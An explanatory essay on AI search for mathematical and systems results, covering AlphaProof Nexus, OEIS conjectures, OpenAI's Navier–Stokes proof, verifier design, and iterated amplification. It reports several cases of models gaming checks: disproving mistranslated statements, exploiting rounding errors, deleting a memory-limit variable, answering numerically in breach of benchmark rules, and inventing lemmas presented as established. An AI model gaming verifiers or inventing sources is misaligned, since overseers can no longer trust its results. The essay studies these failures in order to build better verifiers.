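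The agents' reported costs also exclude both AlphaProof's computing, about $60 per problem, and the time experts spent confirming that each Lean statement matched the original question. Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to work with the system, identified suitable problems, validated solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

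### Highly rated failures

The researchers also read the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of unsolved problems. Many sketches had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that merely restated the theorem, and the model kept doing this even when told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model described as established results, but when the researchers looked for these results, they found that the model had invented them.

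These sketches had received the top ratings even though the rating model's instructions warned against circular reasoning and gaps that hide the central idea. The ratings therefore had the same weakness as the reward models that best-of-n sampling exploits. The damage was smaller because Lean treats an invented theorem as a gap like any other, so the sketches wasted search effort but could not be accepted as proofs.

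Lean did not give this protection when the statement itself was wrong. Problem 125 and part of problem 741 originally asked about "density", and the Lean versions required the share of numbers to approach a limit. The agent's solutions to those versions showed people that the wording was ambiguous. They changed it to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the agent solved both again. For a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, the agent first settled a version about real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

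### A simpler agent settles 147 conjectures

Three months later, Adamczewski (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open*. Each model had little more than a command line, a text editor and a Lean installation, and could either prove or disprove a conjecture. The table includes a random subset of 100 conjectures, for which the models had a larger budget.

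| System | Conjectures | Spending limit for each | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | 492 | – | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures and AlphaProof Nexus settled 44, both at about $10 per success. Adding an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve the results, and neither did using a more elaborate agent with subagents and a memory. Spending ten times as much raised the share of conjectures settled by roughly ten percentage points.

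Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so a better proposer may explain much of the difference. The counting rules also differed. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted conjectures that a manual review had found to be correctly formalised and previously unproven, while Adamczewski counted every formal statement that a model settled. Checking with the comparator, the stricter Lean tool described earlier, lowered the count for Opus 4.8 from 147 to 144.

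If Opus 4.8 spent the reported average of $10 on each of its 147 successes and the full $50 on each of the other 345 conjectures in this benchmark, the total was about $18,700. Including failures, each success then cost roughly $127, almost thirteen times the reported average.

Readers soon found that some of the "settled" conjectures had not been settled. In Adamczewski's *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a thread on a mailing list about integer sequences, Antti Karttunen noticed that one accepted disproof certainly did not disprove the real conjecture, because the formal version had confused two sequences. Another conjecture was that a certain sequence is defined for every positive whole number. The Lean version also included zero, and a model disproved that version by trying zero. An AI wrote in a summary of that disproof that the original conjecture was unaffected.

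These two results cost about a dollar or less. Adamczewski advised list members to distrust any conjecture that a model had settled for under $5. *Mining or Synthesis?* found that when a verifier accepts some wrong answers, they are concentrated in the problems that take the most tries. An error in the formal statement often has the opposite effect, because it makes the problem easier and the search succeeds almost at once.

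### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. Of the four versions in the official problem statement, A and B say that flows stay smooth, while C and D say that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

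OpenAI proved C and D in September 2026. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the search began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They ran a new internal model on all the open Millennium problems and on some easier questions.

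The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages. The groups working on versions A and B were separate from those working on C and D. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions by proving that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

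The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that succeeded had received a prompt containing these shared ideas and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

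The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly 13 million each. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens from all the problems would cost a customer $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

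This massive search differed from the sampling described so far because the agents built on one another's work instead of making 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI describes using Lean only as a final check on one candidate, after the agents had a proof, and doesn't explain how they recognised good partial arguments before then. Lean's kernel can check a proof easily only once it is written in Lean, and here the translation took 17 hours. During the search, much of the selection must have depended on the model's own judgement.

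### Who supplied the method?

On 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released proofs of breakdown for three simpler fluid equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They too relied heavily on AI, including OpenAI's Codex. They started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed over several years.

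Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the method with an abstract equation *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow, *f* is the outside force and *N* stands for the laws of motion. Suppose we already have a smooth flow *u*₁ with force *f*₁. We add a much finer ripple *u*₂, chosen so that

*N*(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − *N*(*u*₁) ≈ 0.

The new flow then needs only a tiny extra force. Repeating this with ever finer ripples can produce a flow that breaks down even though the force stays under control. Tao (2026) noted in a shorter post that the existing flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects that flow.

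The hard part is keeping the total force smooth. A ripple with height ε and frequency *k* has a first derivative of size about ε*k*, a second of about ε*k*², and so on. Suppose the extra forces have frequencies 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with heights 1/*k*³. The first two derivatives of their sum are finite, but every ripple contributes about 1 to the third derivative, so that sum has no limit. For a smooth force, the heights must shrink faster than any power of 1/*k*. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved this for a simpler equation describing flow through a porous medium, but for the Euler equations they had obtained breakdown only with rougher forces. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant of the method that keeps the force smooth for the Euler equations, and Tao thought it would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes.

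Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's result drew on this work. In Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he says that almost nobody else was using a smooth force in this way. He had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions, he got no answer. But he stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

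OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data. The company said it was unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. It also said that the proofs differ significantly. Scientific American reports a narrower claim from Bubeck, that the model solved the Euler problem by completely different means but used a method similar to the pair's in its Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's.

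The similarity alone doesn't show that the drafts reached the model. Versions C and D mention an outside force, so any group working on them would consider one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But these facts explain only the general approach. Alpöge and Buckmaster had very recently found a way to keep the force smooth for the Euler equations. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether any trace of that method was in the model.

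Even if OpenAI is entirely right, people supplied much of the idea. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. The rumour that others had succeeded also mattered. By OpenAI's account it contained no mathematics, but it persuaded the company to pay for the search. It was also inaccurate, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet solved a Millennium problem. Similarly, in the Nikodym experiment with AlphaEvolve, telling the model that a better construction existed changed what it proposed.

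The pair went on to prove breakdown without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists a proof for the Euler equations, which they wrote with Matei Coiculescu, and one for Navier–Stokes. Both proofs have Lean versions and involved a great deal of AI. The Navier–Stokes proof takes a route experts had expected to work. It builds an approximate solution numerically, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby.

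### An unfamiliar construction

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate for an idea that came from the model. A unique game is a list of rules about variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Every rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes very hard once a few rules must fail. With enough possible values, no efficient method could distinguish a game in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can, unless P = NP. The same would hold for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

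OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026 as one of 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years. Proofs in this field often rely on a code, which writes a value as a long redundant string so that checking a few positions reveals most errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the standard ones.

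These were text messages from the first evening, when by Aaronson's account hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 proofs. Moshkovitz also complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she found it impossible to read without AI help. But an expert can recognise an unfamiliar code well before following the whole argument, so her reaction is decent evidence that the construction, unlike the Navier–Stokes method, didn't come from an existing research programme. She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

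The proof has a Lean certificate, though some of the other 371 results do not. A list of successes doesn't show how often the system failed or how much people guided it. Adamczewski made both complaints in August about earlier announcements of this kind.

An even less readable proof followed in November. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a family of functions closely tied to the prime numbers. Tao describes the proof as enormous and written only in Lean. On a very early look, it seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in the Langlands programme, a body of theory connecting number theory with other fields. Mathematicians can't tell which of the proof's ideas are new until they extract its strategy from the code.

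## What the cases share: which verifiers work and in which fields

In every case so far, an automatic check picked a few candidates out of a large number. The table compares the main cases. Its last column lists known faults in the checks, including those that people have repaired.

| Case | Proposer | Verifier | Result of a check | Cost per check | Candidates | What people supplied | How the check went wrong |
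|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on coding tasks | Various language models | Tests | Pass or fail | One run of the tests | Up to 10,000 per task | Tasks and tests | Wrong programs passed incomplete tests |
| FunSearch | Codey | Scoring program | Graded | At most 30 seconds for cap sets | About a million | Skeleton and scoring program, later the symmetry | Bin-packing rules did badly on other kinds of items |
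| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Scoring program | Graded | Up to about 100 hours of computing | Thousands of programs, which can each try millions of constructions | Scoring program, starting program, advice | Programs exploited rounding errors and unchecked points |
| AlphaProof | Network trained on its own proofs | Lean | Pass or fail, plus a learned estimate of difficulty | One Lean command per step | Up to three days of search per Olympiad problem | A million practice problems, Lean versions of the contest problems | Many practice statements were mistranslations |
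| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lean | Pass or fail, plus ratings from a cheaper model | One Lean compilation | Up to 3,000 sessions per problem | Formal statements and corrections to them | Ambiguous statements; high ratings for circular sketches |
| Navier–Stokes run | Unreleased OpenAI model | Largely the model's own judgement, then Lean | Pass or fail at the end | 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof | About 10,000 agents, one final proof | Choice of problem, sharing of ideas, a published method | None reported |

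In every row, people chose the question and the standard for an acceptable answer. Most of the faults are mismatches between the check and the question, such as a test that omits a case or a Lean statement with the wrong meaning. Researchers did not report Lean's kernel accepting an invalid step in any of these runs.

### What a verifier needs

A verifier can check whether a finished candidate is right, and can also guide the search toward a right one. As a check, it must accept wrong answers less often than the proposer produces right ones, or most accepted candidates will be wrong. It must also test the problem we actually want to solve. FunSearch's bin-packing scores were exact, but each covered only one kind of item, so the packing rules it found did badly on other kinds.

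A check must be fast to steer a search, and how fast depends on how many candidates the proposer needs. For cap sets, the search in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* limited each function to 30 seconds. At that limit, 150 processors can test a million functions in a little over two days. If each test took a day, they would need 18 years. AlphaEvolve can use much slower tests because its stronger models need to generate only thousands of programs.

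A verifier also has to withstand the search, because a search for high scores can also find mistakes in the scoring. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three open systems similar to AlphaEvolve on ten problems about the performance of computer systems. One problem was to spread the work of a language model's many subnetworks, called experts, evenly over several chips. A candidate scored well by giving 97% of the experts no weight. On another problem, a program meant to copy data cheaply between clouds cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. On a third, a program deleted the variable that held the chips' memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on.

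Testing the verifier on ordinary wrong answers would not have revealed these faults. The last two arose when the model could rewrite a whole file. It could not change the memory limit when it was allowed to edit only marked parts. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with restricted edits, which reduce the number of tricks the verifier must catch but also shrink the search space.

A single check doesn't have to meet all of these demands. AlphaProof guides its search with a learned estimate that is often wrong, and verifies proofs with Lean. For a problem in Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve's users had a fast check in rounded decimals and a slow one in exact fractions. Using two checks is often the easiest way to get both speed and reliability.

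### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes a general rule. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make this training easier:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
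- The result of a check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from worse to better.

Wei's example of a problem with all five is packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve improved the record, and a later system, ImprovEvolve, improved it again. These results fit the law, but they don't mean the problem is solved. The check can show that one packing is better than another, but it can't show that a packing is the best possible.

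Lean fits less well, because it can't rank two failed proofs. Wei answers that one can average passes and failures over many problems. This works for training, and AlphaProof learned from millions of statements in roughly this way. With only one theorem to prove, there is nothing to average, so AlphaProof trains on variants of it and AlphaProof Nexus rates unfinished proof sketches.

The law also gives little indication of how long a search will take. The problem of finding long sequences with discrepancy 2 meets all five of Wei's conditions, yet AlphaEvolve, a strong search system, reached only a third of the known maximum length. A later system may succeed, so this result doesn't refute the law. Moreover, nobody knows beforehand whether an open problem is solvable.

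Wei's fourth property, that the score follows quality closely, needs to be stricter for large searches. A large search returns the highest-scoring answers, and a score that works well on typical answers can fail on those, as reward models do in best-of-n sampling. The five properties also don't guarantee that the formal question matches the intended one. Models "settled" some OEIS conjectures by exploiting a mistranslation into formal language, and those results were as easy to check as the rest.

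HorizonMath, the benchmark from *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), contains 113 problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Ten are already solved and are used for calibration. Many of the others require an exact formula for a number that people can so far only approximate. Some require a construction that beats a published record, and some require an object that nobody has ever found. One such object is a set of three 10 × 10 Latin squares, grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Laying any one of the three over another must produce every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. A program can check a proposed set immediately, but such a set may not exist.

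The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved 13 of the 113 problems, of which six were open. Nearly all the results come from a single attempt per problem, so they measure how good the proposer is, not what sampling could achieve.

The formula problems show how a nearly perfect check can still miss the point. One asks for a formula for an integral from physics, equal to about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found

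Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The verifier requires agreement to 20 digits where that many are known. A wrong formula of about the right size would match by luck roughly once in 10²⁰ times, so accidental matches are no danger here. The danger is an answer that computes the right number without giving a formula, for instance by evaluating the integral numerically. GPT-5.6 Sol, run through Codex, gave 50 answers that matched the digits but broke the rules, compared with ten valid solutions. Another AI model screens for such answers, and Wang and colleagues concede that it can be fooled. Experts confirmed the six new results by hand.

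### Graded scores and the clicking safe

Suppose a solution has five stages and the proposer gets each one right 1% of the time. If the verifier can check only the complete solution, each try succeeds with probability 0.01⁵, so the search takes ten billion tries on average. If it can check each stage and keep what passes, each stage takes an average of 100 tries and the whole solution takes 500.

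In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon illustrated the same effect with a safe. Its lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100¹⁰ combinations, and a blind search tries half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is defective and clicks when a dial reaches its correct setting, one can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries each, and open the safe after about 500.

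Unreliable clicks are tolerable as long as the door opens only for the right combination. Suppose each wrong setting also has a 1% chance of producing a click. Someone who trusts every click will then get all ten dials right on only about 1% of passes. But the door stays shut after a wrong combination, so that person knows to start again, and needs about 36,000 tries on average. Without a door to test, they would have to accept the first combination, which would be wrong 99% of the time, and they couldn't tell. This is why AlphaProof can use rough estimates during the search, while a reward model that picks the final answer must be much more accurate.

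Partial success helps only if the search keeps it. In Simon's other example, a watch has 1,000 parts, and the watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding each one. If an unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption, only about one attempt in 23,000 produces a watch. A watchmaker who first builds stable units of ten parts completes a unit in about nine of every ten attempts. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve similarly keep partial successes in a database for later attempts to build on, whereas best-of-n sampling starts every attempt from scratch.

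A graded score is useful only if an improvement makes the remaining work easier. This is true of Simon's safe because its dials are independent of one another, but the parts of a mathematical problem often aren't. Many of the highly rated sketches from AlphaProof Nexus had put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, which was as hard to prove as the original problem.

How a verifier scores and reports results can affect what the search finds. Cheng and colleagues advise giving a failed program a low score instead of discarding it. In one run, a program exceeded its 600-second limit, but a repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best of the run. They also varied the feedback the model received on a problem about finishing jobs by a deadline at low cost. The evolved program saved 7.7% when the feedback gave only the overall cost, and 13.0% when it included the five worst cases.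 A full breakdown of every case lowered the saving to 10.2%, apparently because the program overfit the test cases.

Simon thought that problem solvers narrow their search using feedback from the paths they try and experience with similar problems. Training can turn that feedback into experience. AlphaProof's main phase of reinforcement learning used about 80,000 TPU-days, and Hubert and colleagues report that the final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search on each. Earlier versions of the network could not match this even with far more search.

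### How much guidance sampling can replace

One can measure guidance in *bits*, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the proposer lacks log₂(1/*p*) bits of the guidance it would need to succeed every time. Doubling the number of independent tries makes up for one missing bit, so a million tries make up for about 20 bits and a billion for about 30. In AlphaEvolve's experiment on the density of a sum, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the strong one, so it was about one bit worse on that problem.

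This limits what sampling can achieve. Picking out one particular ten-step proof, with 20 legal moves at each step, takes 43 bits. A million tries provide 20 of those bits, and the proposer has to provide the other 23 by making the right proof about ten million times more likely than chance.

FunSearch's set of 512 vectors is far harder to find by chance. Specifying one set of that size in dimension 8 takes about 2,590 bits. Changes of coordinates turn any such set into at most about 10³⁴ equivalent ones, which reduces that by only 113 bits. A million independent tries would have contributed another 20 bits. Nearly all the rest came from the skeleton, the model's bias toward plausible code and the feedback from selection.

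With more feedback, the same number of tries is worth more bits. If only the whole solution can be checked, 500 tries are worth about 9 bits, compared with 33 when each of five stages can be checked and 66 with Simon's clicks. Training can be worth a similar amount. In the earlier example of a ten-tactic proof, raising the chance of each correct tactic from 1% to 50% gains 56 bits. But these calculations require a value for *p*, and for an open problem one can estimate *p* only after a success.

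### Levin's universal search

In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that needs no guidance except a verifier. It runs every possible program at once and gives a program that is ℓ binary digits long a share of about 2⁻ℓ of the computer's time. Each extra digit therefore halves the share. Whenever a program produces an answer, the verifier checks it. If some program of length ℓ finds a right answer and the verifier confirms it within a total time *t*, the whole search takes at most about

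2^ℓ × *t*.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so in theory no method for solving checkable problems can beat Levin's search by more than a constant factor.

The constant makes the search useless in practice. A program of 100 binary digits holds about a dozen characters of text, and its constant, 2¹⁰⁰, is more than 10³⁰. If that program ran for a thousandth of a second, Levin's search could take 4 × 10¹⁹ years to finish running it. The search also depends completely on its verifier. It tries every short program, so if one exploits a flaw in the verifier, the search may well find it before a real solution.

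A language model can be thought of as dividing the time among programs differently from Levin's search. If it writes a suitable program with probability *q*, the search takes about *t*/*q* instead of 2^ℓ × *t*. If *q* is one in a million and *t* is one second, the search takes about 12 days on one processor. The two searches use the same verifier and differ only in the proposer. Under the working definition, that difference is insight, whether it came from people's writing, from training or from earlier searches.

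### Where cheap checks exist

Extremal constructions, such as cap sets and sphere packings, suit the method best. A program can check a construction exactly, its size or density gives a graded score, and the formal question is usually the one people wanted answered. Formal proof has a stricter check but gives less information about partial progress. Training the models that propose proofs has made up for much of that.

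Computer systems performance is a third such field. Cheng and colleagues estimate that more than a third of the papers at five leading systems conferences and journals mainly contribute a performance algorithm. A program can run a standard workload and measure the time, and it is often easy to confirm that the system still works, for example that a scheduler has run every job. Most of the searches by Cheng and colleagues took a few hours, and none cost more than $30.

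The results varied by problem. For spreading experts over chips, one evolved program balanced the load as well as a company's existing program and ran 13 times faster. For copying data between clouds, no system beat the published method. A third problem was to order database transactions to minimize conflicts. When the database had to settle the order as it went along, the search only matched the best published rule, which the model had probably seen in training. When the database could rearrange a whole batch beforehand, the evolved method was 60% better than the same rule. But nobody had published results for that version, so the rule was a weak baseline, as first fit and best fit were for FunSearch.

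Even within computing, some tasks lack a check that is both reliable and fast. Databases often rewrite a query into a faster one, but no program can decide in general whether two queries always give the same result. Training a large model takes too long to repeat thousands of times. Cheng and colleagues also found that the method struggles when several parts of a system must change together.

### Slow experiments, theories and long-range decisions

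Answers to other questions take much longer to check than to propose. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test. In such fields, generating more candidates only adds to the number waiting to be tested.

There is some evidence that the bottleneck in research is moving toward experiments and validation. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion by combining data on the use of AI with a survey of scientists. Of 637 scientists in the survey, 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and they described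 their own work from memory. The survey shows that the impression is widespread, but not how much AI caused the change.

When checks are slow, a good proposer matters more than a large number of candidates. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two drugs, and Google's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The sample is tiny, and the example comes from the system's developer. Testing three candidates instead of one raises the chance of success at most threefold, or less than two bits, so a proposer whose candidates each had a one-in-a-thousand chance would almost certainly fail. The essay treats AlphaEvolve's best candidates for new materials only as leads, because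 someone still has to make and measure them.

Easy verification may not fully explain which fields have had breakthroughs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, including structural biology and materials science. Good data can help train a model to propose better candidates, even where each test is expensive. The two explanations are hard to separate because fields where answers are easy to check also tend to accumulate data.

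Lean can confirm that a new definition or theory is well formed, but not that it is worth having. A search could score definitions by how much they shorten existing proofs, but it would probably produce abbreviations for common phrases. Mathematicians usually judge a definition by the work it makes possible over decades. A search for something checkable can still produce new concepts, as when proving the Unique Games Conjecture required an unfamiliar code.

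Long-range decisions are even harder to verify. A city builds one transit system, the results take decades to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected plans would have done. Sampling a million plans is easy, but the city can't build them all to compare them. A simulation can rank the plans, but the search will then find whichever plan benefits most from the simulation's mistakes.

### Building a verifier where none exists

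People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Once someone has written the tests, checking each additional program takes no more effort than checking the first.

Where the real test is expensive, Cheng and colleagues suggest a series of checks of increasing accuracy. A new network algorithm might go through a rough cost model first, then a detailed simulator, and finally a real network. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand is right, and that the rough check passes every right candidate and 1% of wrong ones. Of 100,000 candidates, about 1,100 will pass, of which 100 are right. Most of the accepted candidates are still wrong, but the expensive test has about 90 times fewer to check. The weakness is that a good candidate rejected by the rough check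 is never tested again, and unusual ideas are the most likely to break a simulator's assumptions.

Another approach is to try to refute each promising candidate. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to state why a candidate should work and propose a test that could prove it wrong. After the search ends, a separate check reruns the winner, and its result can't influence the choice. On 12 tasks about fast algorithms, EPOCH averaged 0.65 during the search, and the best rival averaged 0.53. On inputs not used in the search, from seven tasks, its average lead over that rival was only 0.04. On one task where EPOCH had made some of its largest gains during the search, it fell behind by 0.27. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so they don't measure how much of the lead disappeared. But the reversal is a good reason to keep some tests out of the search.

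Checks on proofs written in ordinary prose are also improving. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs with one that looks for errors and sends back any it finds. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge, the best result. Google DeepMind and others are also investing in automated laboratories to run experiments, though automation can't make cells grow faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

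Someone has to decide what each new verifier should check. Alperen Keles, writing about software, argues that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system. Some AlphaEvolve users found that these decisions can take months.

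## What the cases imply for iterated amplification

Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions that no cheap verifier can settle, such as how to lay out a transit system. The searches described so far all had an automatic check, so they can't test the proposal directly. But they are relevant to one of its oldest difficulties, which is how a tree of people, each doing a little ordinary thinking, could produce an idea that none of them would have had alone.

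### Search in place of a flash of insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this difficulty in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies of an agent that starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of a day, and then shuts down. He asked whether any number of these copies, run one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. People can grasp a second derivative through the everyday idea of acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no similarly intuitive picture for Hessian-free optimisation. The copies could carry out the steps of a larger program that did understand it, but they wouldn't understand what they were doing, so their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did.

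In the discussion below the essay, Christiano answered that HCH can imitate a person's stroke of insight by brute-force search, with many copies proposing solutions and others judging them. Suppose a person working on Köhler's rectangle thinks of drawing the second diagonal on one try in a thousand. Identical copies asked the same question would all give the same answer, so each copy needs a different random starting point. With a few thousand tries, at least one copy will almost certainly draw the line. This is best-of-n sampling inside amplification, and the cases give good evidence that it works when the judging is sound.

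Searching over many proposals is a powerful form of optimisation, and Christiano immediately raised the worry that it may find a proposal that succeeds by exploiting a weakness in the judges. The search then only replaces the problem of finding a good solution with the problem of judging solutions securely. Christiano hopes that much more work can go into judging than into searching. If one copy takes a minute to write a proposal, a thousand copies could spend a day examining it, provided that people can split up the examination.

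Another participant objected that brute force would make the system far too slow. Christiano replied that the full search never has to run, because the trained model replaces most of it. Suppose that in the first round a person draws two proposals from the model and keeps the better one, and the model is then trained to produce the better one directly. In the next round the person again compares two proposals, but each is now as good as the better of two earlier ones. If training worked perfectly, after twenty rounds a single answer would be as good as the best of about a million proposals from the original model, even though the person only ever compared two at a time.

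Real training would fall short of this. If the right idea is too rare to appear among the first successful samples, the model has nothing to learn from, which is why AlphaProof needed easier variants of hard theorems. Some results of a search also have no pattern to learn. A model can learn when a second diagonal is likely to help, but it is unlikely to learn to name the prime factors of a 200-digit number without a search.

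### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is famous for results he seemed to reach by intuition. Alex Zhu, who wrote an FAQ on Christiano's research, used him to test a stronger claim about HCH. Christiano hoped that HCH could be "ascription universal", which roughly means it would know everything that any computation it could run can reasonably be said to know. It should then match an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu could see how explicit steps would let people check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have confirmed most of them, but saw no reason why such steps should reproduce the intuitions behind those results.

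One famous flash of insight looks less mysterious when written out. A friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where the numbers to the left of house *m* have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan at once gave a continued fraction that contained every solution.

The numbers to the left add up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2. Twice that, plus *m* for the house itself, is *m*², which must equal the total for the whole street:

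*m*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If *x* = 2*n* + 1 and *y* = 2*m*, this becomes *x*² − 2*y*² = 1, a case of Pell's equation. Its solutions come from cutting off the continued fraction for √2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), at suitable points. One cut gives 17/12, so *n* = 8 and *m* = 6, which is correct because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 8. A later cut gives 577/408, or house 204 in a street of 288. Someone who had worked with continued fractions for years could plausibly take these steps in under a minute.

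The story of taxi 1729 is similar. Ramanujan told G. H. Hardy that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had written this fact down before he came to Cambridge. Berndt believes Ramanujan worked out every result step by step. If so, what looked like a flash of insight drew on many earlier rounds of work, as Campbell's account would predict. This only partly helps the case for HCH. Anyone can follow the steps from the street puzzle to Pell's equation, but knowing which steps to try depended on years of practice stored in one brain.

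Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety, guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover, working out how and why its methods succeed and then reasoning in the same way. Christiano had assumed a small overhead, so that HCH would need about *kN* steps to gain the knowledge in an *N*-step computation. Wei Dai thought the number of steps could grow much faster than *N*, because understanding an opaque method may require new theory. If *N* is a million and *k* is 10, HCH would need ten million steps on Christiano's assumption, but a trillion if the number grew with the square of *N*. A large overhead would be a serious problem because Christiano wants AI that can compete with systems built without these safeguards, and thinks that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the plan fail.

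The cases show how much easier it can be to check an answer than to learn the ideas behind it. A computer can confirm FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors in a fraction of a second, but Holden's explanation of its structure came three years later. According to Tao, Alpöge's AI-generated proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is written only in Lean. A computer can check it, but mathematicians still have to extract its ideas from the code.

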